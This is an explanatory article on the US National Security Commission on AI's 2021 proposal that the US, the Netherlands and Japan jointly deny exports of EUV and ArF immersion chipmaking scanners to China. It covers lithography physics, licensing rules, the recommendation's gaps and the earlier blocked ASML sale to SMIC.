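# The National Security Commission on AI's proposal to control exports of chipmaking equipment to China

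## What machines make advanced chips, and how can a government restrict their export?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body that the US Congress created in 2018, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chairman was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. NSCAI's *The Final Report* describes its mandate as making recommendations to the President and Congress. It could not issue regulations or refuse licences itself. The commission delivered its final report on 1 March 2021 and closed that October. It recommended, among other things, that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan should, as a rule, refuse to license sales to China of the machines that print advanced computer chips.

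### The machines and the firms that sell them

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a deposition machine lays down a thin film of material, and a machine called a track coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. The lithography machine, or scanner, then shines light through a patterned plate, or mask, to print that layer's pattern in the resist. The track develops the resist, which removes part of it, and an etching machine cuts away the film left uncovered. Engineers use inspection and measurement tools to find defects and check that the new layer lines up with the one below. The fab repeats this process dozens of times. Making a single chip takes over a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

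Official texts call all of this semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts 2025 sales at $136.2 billion. The House Select Committee estimates that five firms hold 80–85% of the market, three of them American, one Dutch and one Japanese.

| Step | What the machine does | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Lays down a thin film | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
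| Resist coating and developing | Prepares the film for printing and develops the print | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Lithography | Prints the pattern with light | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) |
| Etching | Cuts the pattern into the film | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and misalignment | KLA, Applied Materials (US) |

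American firms are strong in almost every category of chipmaking equipment except lithography. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes them as exclusive or dominant suppliers in several categories of deposition, etching and process control (inspection and measurement). But no American firm sells the scanners that print advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML has about 83% of the lithography market as a whole, and the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) credits it with 90% of shipments of the older kind of advanced scanner and all shipments of the newest kind. The US government can block exports of American etching machines on its own, but to block exports of advanced scanners it needs the cooperation of the Dutch government and, to a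 lesser extent, the Japanese government, because Japan's Nikon is the other supplier of the older kind.

### How small a scanner can print

The two kinds of scanner differ in the light they use. The older kind shines ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) from an argon fluoride (ArF) laser through a film of water onto the wafer. This is ArF immersion lithography, which the press often calls immersion DUV, for deep ultraviolet. The newer kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm.

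Wavelength matters because it helps determine the smallest feature a machine can print. ASML gives this relationship, known as the Rayleigh criterion, as *CD = k1 • λ / NA*, where CD is the size of that feature and λ is the wavelength. For a dense pattern of parallel lines, CD is the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, or roughly the width of one line.

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

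The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. In air it cannot exceed 1. Water bends light more than air does, which lifts the ceiling, and ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives 1.35 as the figure for the best immersion machines. The remaining term, k1, stands for everything else a fab can improve: the resist, the angle of the illumination, computed corrections to the mask. Its physical limit is 0.25. A value of 0.3 is demanding but realistic, and it gives:

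- ArF immersion: 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 43 nm
- EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nm

ASML's advertised figures are close to these. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* gives 38 nm for the immersion machine, which implies a k1 of about 0.27, and ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives 13 nm for the standard EUV models, which implies about 0.32. The immersion machine is therefore already near the physical limit of 0.25, where it could print nothing finer than about 36 nm in one exposure.

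EUV reduces line width by a factor of three or more, but almost every material, including glass and air, absorbs light of this wavelength, so ASML had to replace lenses with mirrors and put the whole optical path in a vacuum. A laser produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. The American Enterprise Institute puts the cost of a machine at $150–400 million. ASML has since raised the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which by the same arithmetic reduces the half-pitch to about 7 nm. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel now uses these machines in volume production.

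The industry sells each generation of its technology, called a node, under a name such as "7 nm" or "5 nm", but these names stopped being measurements long ago. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and measured the newest of SMIC's 7 nm-class processes. The tightest wiring had a pitch of 32.5 nm, so its half-pitch was about 16 nm, more than twice the 7 nm in the name. SMIC has no EUV machine, and this half-pitch is less than half the smallest that an immersion machine can print in one exposure.

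### Printing one layer several times

The formula's limit applies to a single exposure. A fab can get around it by using several exposures to build one layer, a technique called multiple patterning.

In the most direct version, the fab splits the pattern between two masks. It prints and etches the first set of lines, then prints and etches the second set in the gaps. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch. *7nm Lithography Choices*, an article published in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering before 7 nm production began, reports that it reduces pitch by 30%.

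Another version needs only one exposure for the lines. The fab prints a row of temporary ridges, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the ridges' side walls. It then removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls in place of each one, which halves the pitch. This is self-aligned double patterning. Using those walls as the ridges for a second round halves the pitch again, and is called self-aligned quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner found traces of both in SMIC's chip. The transistors' fins sit on a grid of about 32 nm, which they infer was made by printing ridges 128 nm apart and dividing that spacing by four. The 32.5 nm wiring also appears to have been made with quadruple patterning, and the next two layers of wiring, at 38 and 40 nm, with double patterning. The coarser wiring above starts at a pitch of about 80 nm, which is just large enough for a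 single exposure.

Side walls produce only stripes, but a circuit needs lines that stop and start. Michael Lercel of ASML explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* that for any pattern other than a grating, the fab needs further exposures to cut the lines. The critical wiring layers at 7 nm took three immersion exposures, compared to one using EUV.

ASML counted 34 lithography steps at 7 nm with immersion alone and 9 with EUV, Semiconductor Engineering reported. A Gartner analyst in Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Fab Challenges* counted more than 80 passes for a 7 nm chip made with immersion, compared with 50 at 28 nm. The two counts can hardly cover the same steps; ASML's presumably includes only the fine layers where either technology could be used. The American Enterprise Institute also counts more than 80 steps in all, with a dozen or so critical layers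 that need two to four exposures each. It estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, does with EUV.

Each additional pass can spoil the chip, which is a bigger problem than the time it takes. ASML quotes an alignment accuracy of 2.5 nm between machines for its NXT:1980Fi, which is about 6% of the width of a 43 nm line and about 16% of a 16 nm line. Quadruple patterning also produces several gaps and widths that must all match, even though they come from different deposition and etching steps. As a hypothetical example, if 25 extra steps (the difference between 34 and 9) each ruined 1% of the chips, the fab would lose 22% of its output to them.

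Real figures for China are scarce. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields (the share of chips that work) as low as 20%. Its paper argues for tighter controls, and SMIC was still developing the process at the time. The 40–50% probably refers to the cost of a wafer, because a fab that discards four in five chips should have a cost per working chip several times its rival's.

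The whole industry, not just Chinese firms, used immersion lithography and multiple patterning for the 16/14 nm and 10 nm nodes, and TSMC planned its first 7 nm process the same way because EUV was not ready. How far a chipmaker can go without EUV therefore depends on how much expense and scrap it will tolerate. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, listed EUV as a requirement at 5 nm and below. A firm that has to compete on cost does need EUV at those nodes, but one with government backing may be able to do without it.

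Khan also writes that immersion is the predominant method from 45 nm down, and that from 28 nm down a fab cannot mass-produce chips without immersion or EUV. Chips of the 28 nm class go into cars and industrial machinery, and ASML markets the NXT:1980Fi for both advanced and mature nodes. The same machine can therefore print an ordinary controller chip or, with enough passes, an AI processor. A government that wants to stop China from making AI processors this way has to decide whether to block the production of ordinary chips too, and the kinds of export control differ in whether they do so.

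### What triggers a licence requirement

Most goods leave the United States without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, handles the exceptions. It writes and enforces the rules for commercial goods with possible military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) groups the relevant controls by what triggers them.

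A government can base a control on the item itself. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a number and a technical description. Anyone who wants to export a matching item to a destination that the entry covers must apply for a licence, regardless of who the buyer is or what the buyer promises. The drawback is that a list-based control also affects makers of car chips if their machines fit the description. The House Select Committee also warns that companies can try to design around technical parameters.

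A government can restrict exports to particular buyers. The US Entity List names foreign firms and institutions, including Huawei and SMIC, and exports to them need a licence even when the same goods could go to other buyers without one. This is the narrowest tool and the easiest to evade, because a new company is not covered until the government adds it to the list. The House Select Committee suspects that Lam Research shifted some sales between 2023 and 2024 from restricted Chinese firms to newer substitutes that BIS had not yet listed, but it does not allege that Lam broke the law.

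A government can instead use an end-use control, which leaves the item off the list and requires a licence only if the item will serve a specified activity. BIS had long used these controls against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and in October 2022 it extended them to the production of advanced chips. In principle, an end-use control can let a fab making car chips buy a machine while blocking its sale to a fab making AI chips. But it works only if the machine stays where the buyer said it would. Khan thought in 2021 that the risk of diversion was low because the machines are room-sized and fragile, the manufacturer usually installs them, and there was no precedent for diversion in China. In 2025 the House Select Committee pointed to Chinese firms stockpiling immersion scanners, purportedly for 28 nm fabs, and wrote that the firms "could be diverting" them to advanced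 production, but it documented no case.

US law can also require American citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting certain activities abroad, even when no American product is involved. This matters for chipmaking because a scanner needs regular visits from specialists to keep running.

### When a licence means a refusal

A licence requirement makes exporters seek government permission rather than banning the export outright, so its effect depends on how officials decide applications. They may review applications case by case, weighing each on its merits, or apply a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception.

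In practice, the effect of a control depends heavily on its licensing policy. Khan observes that most controlled chipmaking equipment was subject to case-by-case review and that licensing officers typically approved applications, so the controls didn't have much effect. For example, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 but with a permissive licensing policy, and according to the House Select Committee, BIS kept granting licences for chipmaking equipment afterwards. The commission asked for the strict policy, "presumptive denial".

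### Reaching machines made abroad

All of this works well enough for machines shipped from California, but ASML ships its machines from the Netherlands. The United States has two ways to claim jurisdiction over those machines.

Under the older rule, a foreign product is subject to US export controls if controlled American components make up more than a set share of its value. This share, called the de minimis threshold, is 25% for most goods bound for China. For example, if a $60 million Dutch scanner contained $12 million of controlled American parts, the share would be 20% and US controls would not apply. If it contained $18 million of those parts, the share would be 30%, and ASML would need a US licence as well as one from the Dutch government. Manufacturers near the threshold therefore have an incentive to buy fewer American parts.

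The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose equipment is such a product, even if the goods contain no American parts. Nearly every chip factory uses American tools, so the rule could apply very widely. BIS made its broadest claim in December 2024, when it asserted jurisdiction over certain foreign chipmaking equipment containing any amount of US-origin chips. Allen and Goldston point out that the rule defines US-origin chips to include effectively every chip on earth, and a modern scanner contains many chips.

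Washington therefore has the legal reach to control almost any scanner in the world, but it has held back for diplomatic reasons. Allies regard such rules as an intrusion on their own law, and McGuire (2025), in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, noted that key allies are exempt from the extraterritorial equipment controls. Decisions about exporting Dutch and Japanese machines have mostly stayed with those countries' governments.

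### Why the international list moves slowly

Those governments take most of their control lists from international agreements. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers chipmaking equipment. It succeeded the committee through which the Western allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), controls on such equipment date from that period and carried over into Wassenaar in 1996. Wassenaar's members agree on a common list of sensitive items, which each then writes into its national law.

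All 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement must agree before an item is added to its control list. One of them is Russia, which has been a target of Western export controls since it annexed Crimea in 2014 and has little reason to help tighten them against China. Even a proposal that no one opposes must go through technical talks, a plenary that normally meets once a year, and then dozens of national procedures, while the chip industry introduces a new node every two or three years. Once an item is listed, members must require a licence to export it, but each can still choose to grant one. Khan therefore expected consensus on new chip controls to be slow and difficult, and proposed that the handful of countries that make the equipment coordinate among themselves.

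Wassenaar allows a country to control more than the common list contains. Allen and Goldston reviewed the laws of the main producing countries and found that most have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, but can generally still put advanced chips and chipmaking equipment under national control without waiting for an international agreement. A lack of legal power therefore does not fully explain an ally's failure to match American controls, and Allen and Goldston also consider the ally's capacity to enforce controls and its willingness to act.

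## What did the commission recommend in 2021?

The commission recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly stop selling advanced chipmaking scanners to China, under one licensing policy. The recommendation takes up a few pages of the commission's final report, which also covers autonomous weapons, intelligence work and the recruitment of engineers. It appears in Chapter 14, on protecting technology, and the details are in that chapter's *Blueprint for Action*, a companion text that assigns each recommendation to a particular official or body. The commission assigned this one to the Departments of Commerce and State, so Congress did not have to act.

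### One licensing policy for three countries

The commission proposed that all three governments apply a presumption of denial to exports of "high-end SME" to China. It named EUV scanners and ArF immersion scanners, along with the specialised resist processing tools, light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers used with EUV scanners. Resist processing tools, also called tracks, are a speciality of Japan's Tokyo Electron. The amplifiers strengthen the laser pulses that vaporise droplets of tin. Controls on these parts would make it harder for a Chinese firm to assemble its own EUV machine from bought components. However, ASML gets its EUV mirrors from Zeiss and its laser amplifiers from Trumpf, which are both based in Germany, outside the three countries.

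The three governments had to act together mainly because of immersion scanners, which both ASML and Nikon make. If the Dutch refused licences and the Japanese did not, Nikon could sell to ASML's Chinese customers. A Dutch refusal alone would keep EUV scanners out of China, because ASML is the only supplier. SMIC had ordered an EUV scanner, but the contract expired before ASML delivered it, and the Dutch government had not said whether it would approve future sales.

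The commission left unclear which immersion scanners it meant. It described the equipment as "capable of producing chips at the 16nm node and below", but an endnote that draws on Khan's policy brief distinguished immersion scanners in general, which can mass-produce 28 nm chips, from "more sophisticated" ones that can go below 16 nm. If the commission meant only the more sophisticated scanners, China could still buy the simpler models. If it meant all immersion scanners, China could buy none, and its fabs would lose access to the machines they use to make car and industrial chips. The second interpretation seems more likely, because the recommendation's heading and an executive order that the commission drafted for the President both name ArF immersion equipment without qualification. The commission gave no technical parameter, such as alignment accuracy, that a licensing officer could use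 to tell one model from another.

### Other equipment later, if at all

Before restricting anything else, Commerce and State would assess how existing US controls had affected China's advanced chip industry and wait to see whether the Netherlands and Japan agreed on scanner controls. The United States "could" then consider controls on additional chokepoints, which are products that chipmakers need and only a few firms in friendly countries make. The commission's example was the atomic layer etching tool, which removes material roughly one layer of atoms at a time. If the review found that existing controls had failed to slow China, the United States might control these tools jointly with Japan and the United Kingdom.

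This sequence put most of the initial cost on the allies. Starting with scanners meant restricting ASML's and Nikon's products first, while Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA could go on selling their tools to Chinese fabs much as before. The phrase "high-end SME" might cover some American tools, but the commission named none.

### Why machines rather than algorithms or chips

The commission explained its reasons at length in its *Draft Final Report* (January 2021). *Technology Protection*, its official summary of the finished chapter, contains the same recommendations on equipment in nearly the same words.

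The commission worried that controlling too little would give competitors sensitive technology, while controlling too much would stifle innovation and weaken American companies. AI made the choice harder than usual because the components that matter most to national security are also ordinary commercial goods. The commission therefore looked for something to restrict that would hurt China a great deal and American industry very little, but it admitted that such targets were "increasingly elusive".

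The commission rejected export controls on algorithms because algorithms are widespread and largely open source. A badly worded control could restrict many commercial products, and software meant for the battlefield was mostly on the Commerce Control List already. Controlling data raised similar problems, although the commission thought sensitive bulk data might be a candidate for controls.

The commission did not want broad controls on chips either. In January it argued that controls on general-purpose chips were unlikely to work because too many countries could make such chips, and Chinese customers would buy elsewhere if the United States acted alone. In the final blueprint, the commission warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" would probably do substantial damage to the American chip industry and might leave the country less competitive overall.

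Chipmaking equipment was a better target because advanced AI depended increasingly on computing power. The commission cited an estimate by the AI company OpenAI that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. China got its high-end chips from foreign firms. It was also the only competitor of the United States trying to build its own cutting-edge chip industry, and it needed foreign machines to do so. According to the *Blueprint for Action*, China imported more chipmaking equipment than any other country, 29% of the world total between 2014 and 2018, and had no top-tier toolmaker of its own. The commission singled out scanners as the most complex and expensive of these machines, with the fewest suppliers.

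The 29% figure supports the argument less directly than it seems to. It covers all chipmaking equipment, including tools for old nodes and for foreign-owned factories in China, so it is a poor guide to how many advanced scanners Chinese firms were buying. A country that takes 29% of the world's imports depends heavily on its suppliers, but the suppliers also depend on its orders, so the toolmakers had a lot to lose from export controls.

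The commission cited jet engines as a precedent, crediting American export controls with frustrating China's attempts to build a modern military engine for nearly 30 years. Its only source was a magazine article, and it did not try to separate the effect of the controls from the difficulty of making jet engines, which would have slowed China anyway. Still, the example shows that the commission wanted to slow the growth of a Chinese industry over decades, as well as keep particular items from the Chinese military.

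### Staying two generations ahead

The commission's goal for chip policy as a whole was for the United States to remain two generations ahead of China "in cutting-edge microelectronics design and fabrication". A new generation arrives every two or three years, so this meant a lead of about four to six years. The commission recommended export controls to slow China down and subsidies to help the United States advance faster.

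The goal of remaining ahead of China suited chip design better than fabrication. In the January draft, NSCAI wrote that the United States had stayed roughly two generations ahead of potential adversaries in designing chips, and it worried that this lead would shrink as physical limits made each generation less of an improvement on the last. In manufacturing, it wrote, the United States had no advanced factory making processors to order for other companies and relied too much on imports. Much of the manufacturing lead over China belonged to Taiwan and South Korea, so the United States would have to build factories as well as block equipment exports to China to meet the goal in fabrication.

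The two-generation goal also fits poorly with the 16 nm threshold. In March 2021 the most advanced phones and laptops contained 5 nm chips. Two generations behind that is 10 nm, and 16 nm is three behind. The commission chose 16 nm because it judged chips at or below that node to be the most useful for advanced AI. Because the threshold is fixed, the mismatch would grow as the industry advances. If the leading chipmakers are several nodes beyond 3 nm in 2030, an official following the two-generation goal could let China buy machines for 7 nm production, while an official following the threshold would have to refuse.

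The commission did not address this conflict. It wrote that Commerce would "by necessity" have to update the performance threshold for AI chips as chips improved, but it made no similar provision for chipmaking machines. Such a provision may have been impossible. A good immersion scanner can print 16 nm chips and, with more passes, 7 nm ones, so a licensing officer cannot approve one use and physically prevent the other.

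### The predicted effect on Chinese factories

The commission expected that a refusal to sell scanners would make it difficult for China to develop cutting-edge production and in particular, according to the January draft, to make 7 nm or 5 nm chips at scale. It also expected the controls to constrain output from existing factories at every node from 16 nm down, because Chinese firms would have trouble repairing or replacing their machines. The *Blueprint for Action* describes this second effect as degrading China's "advanced trailing-edge" capabilities, meaning production at nodes behind the leading edge but still fairly new.

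The second prediction goes further than the measures the commission listed. A Chinese fab that cannot buy new scanners cannot replace a worn-out one, so the measures support that part of the prediction. But repairs require spare parts and visits from specialists, and the commission named only parts for EUV machines, which SMIC did not have. Chinese fabs used immersion scanners and older models. To make repairs difficult, the three governments would have had to restrict parts and servicing for immersion scanners too, which the commission did not explicitly request. Officials could perhaps have read this into "high-end SME", but a control on a machine does not automatically cover its spare parts or the engineers who maintain it.

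The commission expected the controls only to delay China, even if everything went well. In the draft executive order, it wrote that technology protection was meant to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks".

### What it proposed for AI chips

The commission would have let China keep buying the best American AI chips. It proposed an unusually light end-use control that required no licences. Commerce would prohibit sales for mass surveillance. A firm selling high-end AI chips to China would have to certify that the buyer would not use them for designated human rights abuses, and every quarter it would send BIS a list of all such sales, with quantities and buyers' names. The rule would apply only to very powerful or specialised chips: graphics processors, chips designed for a single application and reprogrammable chips, all above a performance threshold.

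The commission's concern here was repression inside China. It cited reports that American-made chips were powering a supercomputer in Xinjiang used for mass surveillance of Uyghurs, and that Chinese firms had filed patents for facial recognition aimed specifically at Uyghurs. More broadly, a commission official told Reuters that China was aggressively promoting authoritarianism around the world, and added, "It boils down to semiconductors." The Financial Express ran the Reuters story as *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*.

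NSCAI thought a list-based control would be unsuitable for this purpose because the vast majority of uses of AI chips are legitimate. A licence requirement would also bring delay and uncertainty for sellers, whereas certification would barely slow a sale. The commission hoped certification would deter American firms from knowingly supplying abusers, and the quarterly reports would let BIS see where the most capable chips were going. But a seller can certify only what it knows about the buyer, and a buyer can lie or resell the chips. The commission conceded that end-use controls would not stop determined adversaries from getting the technology.

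China could therefore have bought the chips but not the machines to make them. This makes sense if the aim is to keep China dependent on foreign suppliers, because American chip companies would keep their Chinese revenue and China would have less prospect of replacing them. It fits less well with another of NSCAI's aims in the same chapter, which was to use export controls, where possible, to keep competitors from obtaining AI capabilities that would give them a strategic or military advantage. A Chinese developer with enough imported processors could pursue such capabilities even if China had no advanced fabs, and only the human rights conditions in the certification scheme would restrict it. Other US rules, such as the Entity List, would still have applied to particular buyers.

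### How subsidies were meant to make up for lost sales

The commission knew it was asking allied governments to hurt some of their most important companies. It noted that those governments might hesitate unless the companies gained sales elsewhere, and proposed creating those sales in the United States.

The main instrument was a refundable tax credit for building and equipping chip factories, which a company would receive in full even if it exceeded the tax the company owed. NSCAI recommended a rate of 40%, and the bill it had in mind would have reduced this to 30% in 2025 and 20% in 2026. At 40%, the credit on a $60 million scanner would be worth $24 million. The commission cited a 2020 report by the consultancy BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which found that existing American incentives lowered the cost of a chip factory by 10–15%, compared with 25–30% in South Korea,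 Taiwan and Singapore. The commission wanted the credit to be open to companies from allied countries, including TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, and it expected the resulting factories to buy Dutch and Japanese machines. In the January draft, it suggested that this new business could make the Dutch and Japanese governments more willing to adopt strict controls.

The toolmakers gain from this part of the plan only if the subsidy leads to a factory that no one would otherwise have built. If TSMC builds in Arizona instead of Taiwan, ASML sells the same number of scanners and still loses its Chinese customers. The blueprint also contains no estimate of the sales the allies would lose or the sales the tax credit would generate, so readers can't tell from it whether the new sales would make up for the lost ones.

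The commission also wanted the US government to fund American development of equipment and components for the 3 nm node and beyond. This made sense because the United States sells no advanced scanners. But a successful American scanner would compete with ASML's, and the Dutch government might reasonably have wondered whether ASML would give up sales in China and then face a subsidised American rival elsewhere.

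### Legal powers for the allies

A government can deny export licences by default only if its law requires exporters to have them. The commission wrote that many allies had no legal authority to impose export controls on their own and left these decisions to the Wassenaar Arrangement or the European Union. It wanted the State and Commerce Departments to urge all of these allies to pass legislation providing that authority and enough staff to use it. The departments were to start with countries that had strong technology industries and weak regulators.

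The commission argued that controls on a product available from several countries are "only as strong as their weakest link". It accepted the Wassenaar Arrangement as the main international forum but did not want it to be the only one, because Russia is a member, decisions require consensus and the common list is not binding. Small groups of producing countries could move faster, provided that each had the power to act.

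The commission did not name the allies that lacked this power. Allen and Goldston found that most of the main producing countries had it by 2025. For the Netherlands and Japan, the harder question in 2021 may have been whether they wanted to use it.

The commission also found that the US departments of Commerce, the Treasury and State lacked the technical staff to design good controls on new technologies. A 2018 law required Commerce to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that were essential to national security and not yet controlled. By March 2021 it had not identified any, a delay the commission called "unacceptable". Commerce's advisory committee on emerging technology, which had roughly 20 outside experts, did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020.

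The remedies in the *Blueprint for Action* include a first list of technologies by the end of 2021 and a network of research centres to advise licensing officials. BIS would have to consult its outside experts before issuing any new control on emerging or foundational technologies, so that officials heard from industry and universities while they could still change the rule. The commission also proposed using AI to help process licence applications. It would at first sort them by risk for human reviewers, and in the longer term it might decide some automatically.

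### The draft executive order

The commission put most of these proposals into a draft executive order. The draft begins with the principle that export controls cannot replace investment and innovation, and that the government should plan the two together. Another principle is that the government should use export controls sparingly but broaden its screening of foreign investment in sensitive American firms, because screening does less harm to industry.

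For export controls the commission added a three-part test:

- A control must be targeted and clearly defined, and focus on chokepoints where it would have a strategic effect on competitors' national security capabilities but smaller repercussions for American industry.
- It must have a clear strategic objective, and its designers must take into account how long a competitor would need to develop a domestic alternative, and at what cost.
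- The United States must coordinate it with the key allies that can make the same technology, so that competitors cannot buy from them what American firms may not sell.

The commission's own proposal for scanners meets the third condition well because it relied entirely on coordination. It meets the first fairly well. EUV machines are a clear chokepoint, with one supplier and few uses outside advanced chips. Immersion machines are a less precise target because many ordinary chips depend on them. The test accounts for harm to American industry but not to Dutch or Japanese industry.

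The proposal falls short on the second condition. The two-generation goal supplies an objective, but the blueprint does not estimate how long China would take to build its own immersion or EUV scanner, or how much that would cost. That estimate matters because a refusal to sell also gives Chinese fabs a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers whose machines they would otherwise ignore. The control would gain the United States a long lead if China needed 20 years to produce a competitive scanner. If China needed only five, ASML might lose its market in exchange for a short delay.

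Section 7 of the draft deals with chipmaking equipment. Within 180 days the Secretary of State, in consultation with the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, would host a meeting with senior representatives of Japan and the Netherlands. The Secretary could also invite other allies that make chipmaking equipment, which would have allowed Germany to attend. The purpose was to align licensing policies "toward a presumptive denial" of exports to China. The Secretary would then have 60 days to report to the President on three matters:

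- whether allies were currently exporting such equipment to China;
- what each country would have to change to match American policy, and whether it was willing to;
- whether there were other opportunities to cooperate on equipment controls.

If the President had signed the order on 1 March 2021, the day the commission published its final report, the meeting would have had to take place by 28 August and the report would have been due by 27 October.

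Section 7 differs slightly in scope from the recommendation. The meeting would cover equipment that was on the Wassenaar list or that a new task force, chaired by Commerce, identified as an emerging or foundational technology. The task force had 120 days to finish its lists, so it could have added machines before the allies met. The recommendation is limited to "high-end" equipment, but the sentence on presumptive denial in Section 7 omits that limit and, taken literally, would include the machines for the oldest and simplest chips. This is probably loose drafting, since the commission insisted elsewhere on narrow controls, but Dutch and Japanese negotiators would have had good reason to ask which version Washington meant.

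Signing the order would have started a negotiation with the allies, but would not itself have restricted any machine sales. The commission did not draft a response in case the allies refused. Section 7 sets no deadline for them to change their rules, and it does not use the foreign direct product rule, under which the US government could have claimed jurisdiction over their machines without their consent.

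## Where did the idea come from, and what was already restricted?

Most of the commission's proposal already existed by March 2021, either as government policy or in think-tank papers. China could not get an EUV scanner, although the Dutch government had never formally refused to let ASML sell one there. BIS's policy was to refuse SMIC some of the equipment for the most advanced nodes. The big exception was immersion scanners, which Chinese fabs could still buy.

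### How immersion scanners escaped the control lists

The Commerce Control List already included various kinds of chipmaking equipment, according to *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, from Georgetown's CSET. Khan noted in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019) that the list followed Wassenaar's for lithography and set a limit of 45 nm.

In an endnote to their Brookings Institution paper, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) pointed out that the export control entry covered all EUV scanners but not the more advanced immersion scanners. They called this a loophole and wanted governments to close it.

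The hole came from the way officials worked out what a scanner could print. The entry covered any scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV, and any other scanner that could print features of 45 nm or less. Officials did not measure those features. They calculated them from the Rayleigh criterion with k1 fixed at 0.35, which for the best immersion machine gives:

0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

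ASML's immersion scanners can print 38 nm lines, but the formula in the export rules calculated their resolution as 50 nm, so the limit did not apply to them. If the formula had used a k1 of 0.3, the result would have been 43 nm, and ASML would have needed a licence for each scanner.

The commission's proposed presumption of denial would have had no effect on a product that needed no licence, so the Netherlands and Japan would first have had to add immersion scanners to their national lists. Read strictly, the draft executive order would have put immersion scanners on the agenda of the allies' meeting only if the new task force had listed them first.

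### The EUV scanner that SMIC never received

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV scanner to China, where SMIC had ordered one. The Trump administration then campaigned extensively to block the sale, according to Reuters's *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020). Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the prime minister, Mark Rutte. Evertiq's *Dutch cancel ASML chip-equipment sale to China*, a trade-press summary of the Reuters story, dates the start of the campaign to late 2018 and mentions at least four meetings. When Rutte visited Washington in July 2019, the deputy national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, raised the sale with the officials who came with him, according to PhoneArena's *Trump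 administration convinced the Dutch not to ship advanced chip-making equipment*.

Washington relied on persuasion because it could not compel ASML. Van Gerven wrote in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure* that the US government formally had no means of stopping the sale. The scanner's American content was presumably below the 25% de minimis threshold.

The Dutch licence came up for renewal at about the time of Rutte's visit. The government did not renew it, and ASML did not ship the scanner. Letting the licence lapse was a weaker step than the "ban" or "denial" that Khan and Flynn describe, or the cancelled sale in Evertiq's headline. The Dutch government did not announce a refusal, which it would have had to defend to the Chinese government, and a later cabinet could have issued a new licence without changing any law.

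The episode showed that the Dutch would give way to American pressure, but it took months of lobbying by some of the most senior people in the US government, even though this was an easy case. It involved one machine, which only ASML made, and ASML had other buyers. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, said in January 2020 that if ASML could not ship to one customer or country, it would ship to another. Immersion scanners would be harder to restrict. According to Khan's 2019 paper, China accounted for 15% of ASML's revenue, and since no Chinese chipmaker had received an EUV scanner, that money must have come mostly from immersion scanners, older models and servicing.

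### The measures against Huawei and SMIC

BIS had put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them in Taiwan. On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule so that a foreign fab using American equipment needed a US licence to make chips to Huawei's designs. On 17 August BIS extended the rule again, to cover almost any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the transaction.

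These rules used chipmaking equipment as a legal basis for controlling chips. They were not aimed at sales of equipment to Chinese fabs, and they gave foreign fabs a reason to avoid American tools. A fab that bought a Japanese etching machine instead of an American one had one less reason to worry about American export rules. SEMI (2020), the trade association for chipmakers' suppliers, complained that the May rule had already cost $17 million in lost sales and that the August rule would damage the American industry further. SEMI is a lobby group, and the sum is tiny for an industry of this size, but the incentive to avoid American tools was real. The commission preferred joint controls partly for this reason.

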